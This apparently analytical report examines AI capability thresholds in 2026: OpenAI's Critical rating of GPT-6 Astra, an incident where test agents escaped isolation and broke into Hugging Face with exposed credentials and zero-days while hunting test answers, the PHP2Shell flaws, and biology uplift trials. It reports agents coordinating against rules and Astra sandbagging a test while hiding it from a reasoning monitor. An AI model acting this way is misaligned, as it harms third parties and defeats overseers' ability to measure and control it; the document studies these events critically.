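If a model reaches Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The 2025 text describes the High standard but leaves the Critical one for later. OpenAI wrote then that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

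On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI still rated Astra under the old definitions. It does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* overlaps with the existing framework and serves to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's protections during research, internal use and release.

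OpenAI slowed its work in the summer but never stopped it entirely:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July 9 | Rated GPT-5.6 High and not Critical |
| August 7 | Could not rule out Critical for Astra, and paused Astra work that did not meet new security requirements |
| August 18 | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| August 28 | Restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra |
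| September 1 | Rated Astra Critical |
| September 3 | Began releasing Astra |

The two-week pause followed an intrusion by another unreleased OpenAI model into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so not all of these steps were a response to the Critical level. OpenAI continued some Astra training and testing under stricter controls, as well as smaller training runs while it checked its safeguards.

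Whether this complied with the framework depends on when the instruction to halt took effect. If it applied from August 7, when Critical became a real possibility, OpenAI did not comply, because it continued developing the model. If it applied only from the formal rating on September 1, OpenAI had already specified its safeguards and did not have to halt development. The text slightly favors the second reading, because it requires extra safeguards for a model that OpenAI only forecasts will reach Critical, but ties the halt to reaching that level.

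The second reading also makes the instruction very weak, because a company that decides when to issue the rating can avoid a halt by waiting until its safeguards are ready. The framework would have allowed OpenAI to delay the rating for this purpose, but nothing suggests that it did, and the company announced its doubts within a day.

There is a practical argument for what OpenAI did. It can't test a model's safeguards without running the model, and a complete stop would have delayed safety research along with everything else. OpenAI moved safety work to the new, more secure environments first. It also required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, which took roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. If the system flagged a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff had 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm. Otherwise, they were expected to pause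 the work. These measures are substantial, but outsiders can't easily assess OpenAI's decisions because it wrote the Critical standard while applying it and published only a summary of the report showing that Astra met it.

*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which was responsible for such judgments. OpenAI disputed this and said the team still existed.

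OpenAI released Astra with the same distinction between permitted and blocked steps that Anthropic had drawn with Fable. According to OpenAI, ordinary users can have Astra review code for flaws and repair them, but it refuses to write exploits, even to confirm that a flaw is real. OpenAI planned to loosen the restrictions later for vetted defenders through the Daybreak program. The company recognises that users can get around such filters by splitting a task across several sessions or accounts. It therefore tries to assess risk over a whole campaign and gives its monitoring systems more context for users it considers high-risk.

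### Less than eight weeks between the ratings

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical 54 days after it rated GPT-5.6 High. It gave its first High rating, as a precaution, in February, about seven months before the Critical rating.

The publication dates exaggerate the speed of the improvement, because Astra was probably already in training when the GPT-5.6 card came out. Some of the difference between "no functional chain" and a complete one could also be due to the set-up. OpenAI tested Sol on VulnLMP and Astra in the expert-led assessments, and has not reported how Sol would have done with the same 64 assistants and number of hours. But Astra also did far better on the recent flaws, Sandbox Bench and FrontierCyber, where the comparisons are more like for like, so most of the improvement is likely to be real.

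Either way, the short interval is a problem for anyone relying on the ratings. According to the July card, Sol could not complete an exploit against hardened software, and defenders had an opportunity that "may narrow". Less than two months later, OpenAI was selling a model that could complete such an exploit. New security controls for training can take longer than that to build. On August 18, a significant number of OpenAI's Astra projects were still waiting to move to environments that met the new requirements.

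The July card reported that Sol had built exploit primitives in hardened programs, which was a warning. The framework attached no consequence to these primitives, because Sol was already High and a primitive is not a functional exploit. If OpenAI had made them a trigger for the stricter controls, it could have begun applying those controls to its next model at least four weeks before August 7. This would not have required a new test, because VulnLMP and ExploitBench already recorded primitives separately from crashes and finished exploits.

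A trigger of this kind still assumes that the model performs as well as it can when tested, and results from Astra make that assumption less safe. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate failures. The same monitor caught nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI found no such concealment when it only told Astra that a monitor was watching. The Critical rating is unaffected, since a model can't fake a working exploit by holding back, but a finding that a future model falls short of a threshold would be easier to doubt.

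## Two incidents of 2026: Hugging Face and the PHP flaws

The evidence behind the July and September ratings came almost entirely from tests. Two events in 2026 showed what happens to real systems when AI finds and exploits flaws, with opposite results. In July, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, the company that hosts AI models and datasets, and went from finding flaws to taking private data within days. In October, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, fixed two critical flaws after audits that used AI. Many people expected a wave of attacks on websites, but it mostly did not happen.

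### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, where an unfinished exploit scores zero. To measure the models' full ability, it had left off many of the safeguards its public products have. The isolation meant to keep the models inside the test environment failed.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a timeline of the intrusion. On July 10, agents (copies of a model, each working on its own task) found Hugging Face login details that people had left exposed online. On July 11 they used zero-days to run commands on Hugging Face's computers, and by July 12 they had spread much further. They ran code on dozens of servers, took full control of at least one and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI's own security alert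 came on July 19, and OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21.

The agents were looking for the answers to the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the text they were supposed to retrieve, but they had read online that the grader also checked how a model had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

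The main system involved was a research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI never intended to release. Sol had a smaller role. Its agents repeated an exploit and copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* puts the number at about 17,600 actions over roughly four and a half days. The total shows persistence more than skill, because failed actions count too. But persistence is useful to an attacker, and few human intruders could keep up that pace over a weekend.

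### What the July rule-out covered

On July 9, OpenAI published its finding that GPT-5.6 had reached the High capability threshold but not the Critical one. Two days later, OpenAI's models were running commands on another company's systems. The finding could still be correct, for three reasons.

One is that it covered only the GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI (2026) initially described the research model as "even more capable" than Sol, and Sol's known part in the intrusion was mostly to repeat what other agents had worked out. Sol's part is still an example of a model getting further once it is given a difficult step, although the help came from another model rather than a person.

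The agents had separate tasks and were not supposed to communicate, but they also found ways to share discoveries and divide up the work. To illustrate the effect with invented figures, suppose an attack has three steps and an agent has a 10% chance of completing each. One agent completes the attack 0.1% of the time, and at least one of 30 agents working separately does so about 3% of the time. If all 30 try each step and share whatever works, they complete each step 96% of the time and the whole attack 88% of the time. Real agents make correlated mistakes and get in each other's way, as these did, so the true gain would be smaller. Still, ruling out a capability by testing agents alone could miss most of what a group can do. OpenAI's July test let a model pursue many lines of investigation in parallel, but OpenAI has not said how that compared with the scale of the July collaboration.

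Finally, the targets were different. For the rule-out, Sol had to build complete exploits for browsers and other hardened programs, with access to their source code. Hugging Face was a live company network, and the agents attacked it without source code. Some of its weak points, such as the exposed login details, didn't depend on how well the software was written, so a model could easily fail to exploit a browser and still break into a company's network.

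The intrusion is therefore consistent with the July finding about Sol, but it shows that the finding was a poor guide to what OpenAI's models could do that month, since the published assessment didn't include the most capable model involved. The intrusion also gave the company evidence it had lacked, because the long operations in Sol's assessment took place on simulated networks, whereas Hugging Face had a security team that detected and stopped the agents. OpenAI concluded that the abilities seen on the UK institute's ranges "do apply in real-world settings".

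### Was the research model Critical?

The research model could meet the Critical level even though nobody planned to release it. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...*, asked outside experts whether it had. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI said it looked "awfully like" a model that met the criteria. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, agreed on a plain reading of the definition, but noted that it mentions zero-days of "all severity levels" and that the flaws used here might not include the most severe kinds. Both work for organisations that campaign for stricter rules, and they commented four days after OpenAI's first, preliminary statement.

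Johnson's doubt concerns only one of the two ways to reach Critical. There is a stronger case that the agents met the other, a novel end-to-end attack on a hardened target. They used previously unknown flaws, no person directed them, and nobody had given them the goal of attacking Hugging Face. It is unclear whether Hugging Face counts as hardened. It lets strangers upload files for its servers to process, which makes it harder to protect than most companies but also gives it more reason to strengthen its defenses.

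OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating. In late July it promised to take its findings to the bodies that oversee the framework, but it did not rate the research model in its August account. On September 1 it called Astra its first Critical model, implying that the research model had not reached that level, and it has not explained why. Independent investigators could have helped to settle the question, but the August report by METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems, covers why the models misbehaved rather than how capable they were.

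In practice, OpenAI treated the model as too dangerous to keep using. It deactivated the model, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access. A Critical rating would have added a public commitment and made it easier to check whether the company was following its own rules.

The incident also exposed a weakness in the safeguards that come with High. Nolan describes a February dispute about protections against a model's misbehaviour during large-scale internal use. OpenAI had argued that these were required only when a model combined high cyber ability with the ability to work independently for long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked independently for days. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. It later estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a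 day before the break-in. If safeguards are required only once both abilities are present, a company can be unprepared when the second one appears, especially if it first appears during the test meant to detect it.

In late May, about six weeks before the complete attack, an internal OpenAI team saw some of the unauthorised behaviour in the company's own systems. This behaviour included partial steps towards an attack, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant it was. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signs should have led to an earlier response.

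### From a suspected flaw to a repair

PHP's developers had a longer warning. In 2024, a developer found the first signs of one of the two flaws while fixing a different problem. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that people suspected the flaw could be exploited but found no way to do so. Every proposed repair had drawbacks, and the few developers who understood that part of the code were busy. Work stalled for months at a time, a delay the foundation calls "a structural failure".

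On July 30, 2026, the security company Calif began auditing PHP under an OpenAI program for protecting open-source software. Twelve days later, Calif reported a way to take over servers through a suspected flaw in PHP, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. Fixing it became the PHP Foundation's top priority. In *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, Whittaker (2026) credits the working exploits to a new group of researchers and some help from AI. The foundation does not separate the work of the AI tools from that of the people using them, so we can't tell from this case what a model would have achieved alone.

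| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 11 | Calif and OpenAI report the flaw |
| October 17 | Amazon sees the first attempted attacks |
| October 20 | The flaws' official identifiers leak, and PHP's developers announce a repair for the next day |
| October 21 | PHP releases the repair, a day earlier than planned |
| Around October 26 | First reports of successful attacks on decoy servers |
| October 28 | First report of breaches at real organisations |
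| November 23 | Report of a new flaw that reopens the same line of attack |

After the flaw was discovered in 2024, PHP's developers put off the repair, partly because nobody had shown that the flaw could be exploited. The repair was ready 71 days after somebody did. An AI developer that sets its threshold at exploit development makes a similar choice, because it does not act on discovery until someone demonstrates exploitation. Waiting was tolerable for PHP while people took two years to get from discovery to an exploit. It would be much riskier if AI routinely cut that interval to twelve days and attackers were the first to succeed.

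### What attackers managed to do

Attackers first tried to exploit the two PHP flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, four days before the patches, and mass activity began shortly after them, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. Riley (2026), in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*, reported millions of attempts by October 22.

Very few attempts seem to have worked. GreyNoise, which runs decoy servers to watch attackers, counted 209,276 attempts from 414 addresses between October 21 and October 28. Its *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) confirms two successes, both on the last day and from the same address. That is roughly one in 100,000, but it isn't a true success rate because some attempts may have reached decoys that could not be broken into. Around October 26, the security specialist Adrian Sanabria wrote that another researcher's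 decoys had also been hit, but that he had seen no evidence of breaches at real organisations.

That changed two days later, when Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls, with targets in four countries, and reached a network linked to the US government. If the report is right, a skilled group had a working attack within about a week of the repair.

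Accounts of the overall damage differ. Ferreira's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026), published in early November, ran under a headline about an exploit that "ravages servers". But Whittaker had concluded a few days earlier that defenders had largely averted mass hacks, and SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reached the same conclusion. In December, Irei's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) asked whether the security profession had overreacted. The evidence fits a small number of serious breaches better than widespread destruction, although quiet intrusions may go undetected for months.

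### What stood in the way

Several things kept known flaws in most of the web from causing mass harm. The flaws were hard to exploit. Calif and Trail of Bits, another security firm, had working exploits but kept them private, and Sanabria judged that none of the exploits circulating in public worked. The largest web hosts got the fix before everyone else, under an arrangement that mostly stayed secret. *Your WordPress.com Site Is Protected Against PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities* (Stewart, 2026) told customers on release day that they needed to do nothing. Everyone else had a day's warning. *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (Redmond, 2026) passed on the developers' advice to prepare and their severity score of 9.2 out of 10.

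GreyNoise left some of its decoy servers vulnerable on purpose, so repairs can't explain why attacks on them failed. If those servers were online all week, attackers lacked a working exploit until October 28. In the first week, the difficulty of exploiting the servers probably did more than repairs to hold back the many unskilled attackers.

But weaponization was difficult for other people partly because the defenders kept Calif's exploit secret while the repair spread. If Calif had published it on August 11, unskilled attackers could have copied it, and the big hosts would have had no repair to install. Secrecy worked because the first people to build a working exploit wanted to fix PHP. Whittaker thinks the defenders were also lucky and may not be next time.

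These barriers did less to stop skilled attackers, who could build an exploit themselves and choose targets that nobody had repaired. Many servers were running outdated versions of PHP, and equipment such as firewalls and routers often contains PHP that its owners rarely think about. A month later, Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, reported that another vulnerability had reopened the attack path after the repair.

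### How far two events can move a threshold

Neither incident is enough to settle how strict or early thresholds should be, because each is only one case. Supporters of strict, early thresholds could cite Hugging Face, where the agents went from exposed login details to a large intrusion in about two days. The PHP flaws could be used to argue for later thresholds, since an exploit existed for ten weeks before the repair and most websites were unharmed.

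A single case can't establish a rate. If an observer starts out thinking it equally likely that one in ten flaws as serious as PHP's leads to mass attacks or that half of them do, then after one such flaw passes without mass attacks, the observer should be 64% confident in the one-in-ten rate. That is hardly enough to decide where a safeguard should begin. The Hugging Face case has a selection problem, since the intrusion became widely known because it succeeded, and there is no public count of test runs in which models tried something comparable and failed.

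The two cases also differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of AI. At Hugging Face, a group of agents with very large computing budgets attacked one company and could use any route that worked. The PHP attackers were mostly people using poor-quality exploits against millions of servers. A capable model might have helped them move quickly from known flaws to completed attacks, but the public record contains no test of that.

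Neither event measured a model's capability in the way a threshold requires. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. The models' underlying skill was the same in both settings, so how often incidents occur depends heavily on safeguards and on what a model is inclined to do. A year with few incidents could mean that models are weak or that their safeguards are working, and a company that relaxed its thresholds after such a year might remove the safeguards that had prevented incidents.

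## Knowledge and laboratory work: the biology uplift trials

A model can attack a computer network by itself, but a person still has to do most of the laboratory work needed to make a biological weapon. The best evidence on uplift in biology therefore comes from controlled trials in which people with and without AI attempt the same tasks.

Two trials published in February 2026 produced seemingly contradictory results. In one, novices working at a computer answered difficult biology questions several times as accurately with AI as without it. In the other, which took place in a laboratory, novices with AI completed the main sequence of tasks no more often than novices without it. The same models could therefore have crossed a threshold for knowledge but not one for finished laboratory work.

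### Early trials of written plans

The first sizeable trials, in early 2024, tested only planning. OpenAI gave 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students questions about the steps of creating a biological threat. Some could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the others only the internet. GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy scores by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. RAND, a US research institute, compared attack plans that teams made with and without a language model. Teams using one model did slightly worse than those with only the internet, and teams using another did slightly better. Chance could explain the differences in both studies. GPT-4 was far weaker than today's models, and the RAND teams used public versions that sometimes refused to help.

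Few companies followed with their own trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven AI developers and lists a trial only for Anthropic. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either basic internet resources or a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. A trial this small can detect only a very large effect, and someone with a good plan would still have to do all the laboratory work.

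### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Before 2026, the published trials of hands-on laboratory work were pilots with ten people or fewer, including one at Los Alamos National Laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial for which Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 participants. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked four hours a day, five days a week, from late June to late August 2025.

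The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI as well as the internet. They could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet, and the researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of. Nobody in either group could ask another person for help, even on a web forum.

The tasks simulated building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used low-risk materials and a virus that can't reproduce by itself. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to work out the method and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

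In some ways this was easier than a real attempt. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain materials, and never had to use the product of one task in the next. In other ways it was harder, because a real attacker could work longer hours, study at home and ask for advice.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
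| Growing cells (core task) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core task) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the harmless virus (core task) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The researchers registered the last row as their main measure before the trial began. Its P value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four.

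### Nine people out of 153

Four of the 77 people in the AI group finished (5.2%), compared with five of 76 in the other group (6.6%). If two more people in the AI group had finished, its completion rate would have been higher than the other group's, at 7.8%.

About 14 people in the AI group produced the virus, the last of the three core tasks, compared with about nine in the internet group. But only four of the 14 also completed the other two core tasks, while five of the nine did. The AI group was therefore more successful at the last task but less successful at the whole sequence, where the difference between the groups depended on a few people.

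So few people succeeded that the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, or about 14 and 31 people respectively. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By a standard formula, a trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

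The trial does provide strong evidence against a large effect. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, collected predictions of the outcome from 77 people while the trial was under way. They included biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was that 12% would finish without AI and 27% with it. If the true rate with AI had been 27%, four or fewer successes among 77 participants would happen about once in a million trials. The virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% without AI and 40% with it. The superforecasters were closest, with 8% and 16%.

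In the internet group, five people with almost no experience completed all three core tasks in about 156 hours, using search engines and videos. In a METR commentary, a researcher who worked on the trial considers this baseline valuable because experts had disagreed widely about what novices could do unaided. Later trials can now be compared with it.

### Progress short of the finish

When most people fail a task, the pass rate doesn't distinguish those who nearly succeeded from those who never started. Hong and colleagues therefore also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people passed each one. The AI group did better at every step except the last step of assembling DNA, or 21 of the 22. (Active Site's own summary counts 16 of 17.)

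The results from the 22 steps are weaker evidence than they appear, because the steps aren't independent. If they were, 21 or more results in AI's favour would be extraordinarily unlikely by chance. But the same people are counted repeatedly, and nobody can pass a later step without passing the earlier ones. More people in the AI group started the tasks, and an early lead like that carries through to every later count. A statistical model that allows for the order of the steps gave a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI users got further. This is decent evidence of some help, but it doesn't show that the help was large.

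AI helped most clearly with growing cells. AI users succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 62.5% of the internet group, a difference that chance alone would produce about one time in 40. Because the researchers tested several tasks and counted participants in two ways, this result is weaker evidence than it would be if they had run only one test.

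Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which uses the results of each task to make the estimates for the others more precise. It estimates that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core sequence by 1.32, with a 95% range from 0.69 to 2.35. If five people in a group would finish the sequence without AI, that range means between three and twelve would finish with it. The model gives a 78% probability that AI helped at all with the sequence. For a typical task of this sort, it estimates that AI multiplied the chance of completion by 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

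The researchers added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance. But it uses far more of the data than a comparison of four people with five. The results suggest that mid-2025 models probably helped novices a little and almost certainly did not help them as much as the experts had predicted.

### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

Many people attributed the result to tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes from practice and is hard to put into words. Some of the trial's findings fit this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show how to do something. Over the eight weeks, AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

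Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks with colleagues at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. Their paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, supports a different explanation for part of the result. They focused on assembling DNA, the task on which AI users did worse. The first step is choosing materials and a method, which a person can do entirely at a computer, so AI should have been most useful there.

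The original study counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials because they had requested them. Only 12 of them succeeded, so the hands-on work looked like the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the hands-on part was as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56).

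Of the 60 people who requested any materials, 31 made mistakes before their skill with laboratory equipment could matter. If all 60 had chosen correctly and 41% had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes, compared with 14 in the internet group. This estimate is optimistic because the people who chose well were probably also better in the laboratory. Still, mistakes at the computer could have concealed a substantial benefit.

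According to Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. This is evidence about the models' advice, and nobody yet knows how novices would use it in a laboratory. The forecasters, who made their predictions well before this analysis came out, expected only a small change. After learning the 2025 results, they predicted that 7% of the AI group would finish if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030.

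### A trial at the computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology tasks that they could do entirely on a computer. The tasks ranged from multiple-choice questions to programming and design problems that could take up to 13 hours. As in the laboratory trial, novices could use several leading models from 2025 in one condition and only the internet in the other.

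With AI, the novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper calls this "4.16 times more accurate", with a 95% range from 2.63 to 6.87, but those figures are odds ratios, which compare the odds of a right answer with and without AI. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5. The gain is large by either measure, though novices using AI still got more than four out of five answers wrong.

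AI users did better on seven of the eight sets. The exception was a long virology design problem for which the researchers had given participants the key scientific paper, which probably removed much of the need for AI. On four sets, Zhang and colleagues could also compare the novices with experts who had no AI, and the novices with AI outscored the experts on three. In one virology test, for example, the novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts scored 22.2%. The comparison favors the novices, though, because they had ample time and the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

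The trial also had few participants relative to its number of questions. Ten people without a scientific background did all the written and multiple-choice work over two months, switching between the two conditions. Another 47, who had scientific training and could program, did the longer tasks, usually one each. Results from ten people may not hold for novices in general, even if each person answers many questions.

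On several sets, the best model working alone beat novices using AI, by 60.5% to 42.2% in one case. The novices often failed to draw out the models' best answers or overruled good ones. The elicitation gap therefore applies to people as well as to test software, and an uplift trial measures the user's skill with AI along with the model's ability. About 90% of AI users gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards.

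### How both results can hold

One might expect a gain in knowledge to improve results in the laboratory, because success requires both knowing what to do and being able to do it. The chance of success is one probability multiplied by the other, so if AI tripled the chance of knowing what to do and changed nothing else, it would triple the chance of success. The laboratory trial would probably have detected an effect that big.

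The gain can disappear if the internet group already had most of the knowledge it needed. A novice may never find the answer to a hard exam question online, but with eight weeks, lab equipment and unlimited attempts, they can watch a video, try the method, see it fail and look for the reason. If they have a 90% chance of eventually working out what to do, perfect advice can raise their chance of success by only about a ninth in relative terms. By the same arithmetic, perfect flaw-finding barely helps an attacker whose main difficulty is exploitation.

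That explanation fits growing cells, where most people succeeded without AI, better than it fits assembling DNA. A lack of knowledge did hold people back in DNA assembly, but the models often gave them wrong information. A model that answers most test questions correctly can still fail a novice, because one wrong choice of materials can ruin weeks of laboratory work.

The users also differed. Some participants in the computer trial had experience testing AI models or writing instructions for them. The laboratory participants had four hours of general training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a failing experiment. It isn't clear how much this mattered, since heavier users of AI were not significantly more successful at growing cells.

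*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, likewise suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. A developer that tests only knowledge will judge a model dangerous earlier than one that waits for a laboratory trial, and neither result can substitute for the other.

### Newer models and more experienced people

Other evidence suggests that AI helps novices more than the Active Site result indicates. A UK AI Security Institute report, covered in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus with AI as with only the internet. It also found that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help, and that models were much better than experts with doctorates at diagnosing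 failed experiments. The fivefold figure is for written plans, so it agrees with the computer trial and doesn't contradict the laboratory one. The finding about laboratory tasks is harder to assess, because some novices in the Active Site trial also succeeded without AI.

Anthropic has run trials with biologists with doctorates. In 2025, participants scored 1.97 times as high on a virus reconstruction plan with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. In a 2026 trial with 33 people, scores averaged 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 without it. The graders considered none of the plans fully workable.

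In its virology trials, Anthropic also counts critical failures, meaning mistakes serious enough to ruin the work. Plans that people wrote with Claude Mythos Preview contained 4.3 on average, compared with 5.6 for Opus 4.5 and 6.6 for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 is newer than Opus 4.5, yet its users made more of these mistakes, so a difference of one failure may be due more to who took part than to the model. The count shows how far people still are from a complete plan, which an average score can hide.

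All of these expert trials ended with a written plan. No published trial appears to have tested whether AI makes experienced people more successful in a laboratory, and none appears to have repeated the Active Site trial with 2026 models.

Developers have begun to test how much of the work a model can do without a skilled person. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to carry out a simulated laboratory workflow with harmless organisms by itself. If automated equipment could do the physical work on a model's instructions, a novice's lack of manual skill would matter much less, and trials like Active Site's would overstate how well it protects against misuse. But a simulation can't show whether the instructions would work on real equipment.

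### Novices or experts

Some critics of the Active Site trial think it tested the wrong people. Experts know which questions to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, so they should benefit from a new model before novices do. By the time a trial shows that novices can complete dangerous work with AI, people with partial training may have been able to do so for a year or more, in which case a threshold based on novices' performance would be triggered too late.

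Some historical cases support the critics. The biological programme of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, included people with graduate training. US investigators concluded that a senior biodefence researcher had sent the anthrax letters of 2001. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, experts gained more from GPT-4 than students did, which also fits the critics' argument, although neither gain was statistically significant.

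The usual reply is that there are many more novices than experts. If one person in a million wanted to commit mass murder, there would be 300 such people among 300 million Americans but only 0.2 among the 200,000 with doctorates in biology. For the two groups to be equally dangerous, an expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice. This may not be an enormous advantage for a difficult attack, because if a novice's chance is one in 100,000, an expert's would need to be only 1.5%. The argument from numbers is therefore stronger when novices are closer to succeeding, and weakest when they are still far from it, which is when the critics want a warning.

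Another reply is that a fully trained expert may not need AI. Someone who can already do every step gains speed from a model but no new ability. AI may make the most difference to people in between, such as a graduate with good laboratory skills who lacks one piece of specialist knowledge. Trials of complete beginners or senior virologists would not measure the effect on such people.

Novices can also pick up useful skills easily. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and colleagues at SecureBio (2026) estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs weeks to months to learn to carry out a whole procedure reliably and years to learn to diagnose unfamiliar failures. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, so inexperience offers little protection.

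The Active Site trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which many people had thought would require personal teaching, but most participants failed at the other two core tasks. The trial's 156 hours amount to about four working weeks, so it ended around the time when Jia and colleagues estimate that beginners would just be starting to manage whole procedures. A determined attacker wouldn't stop then, and a longer trial might find higher completion rates in both groups. It is unknown whether AI would widen or narrow the difference between them.

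Trials with experts are possible but harder to run. Novices are similar enough that random assignment produces comparable groups, while one expert may have three years of experience and another twenty. Researchers could control for this by having each expert do two matched tasks, one with AI and one without, and comparing each expert's two results. METR adds that experts are hard to recruit, success at original research is harder to define than success at a standard procedure, and work closer to real weapons needs stricter oversight. It recommends starting pilot studies now.

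### Results that arrive after the models have changed

Four new leading models came out while the Active Site trial was running. The participants finished in August 2025, and the results appeared in February 2026. A company that has days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it can't wait for a study like this. METR's commentary therefore proposes running large trials perhaps twice a year, each covering several models, and using them to check how well quicker tests predict real performance. Companies would still run the quicker tests on every model.

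The trial cost $1.9 million, which is within the range for building a good set of biology questions. METR estimates that one leading test cost $0.4 million and another $2.9 million. The bigger obstacle is staff time, as the trial took four people more than a year of concentrated work. METR expects later trials to be faster, and adding another model to a trial that already has its participants costs little.

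A trial after release is useful only if the developer can still act on the results. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can tighten the safeguards when the results come in, and a few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable. Developers can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so they would need the evidence before release, or would have to rely on quick tests and leave a wide margin for error.

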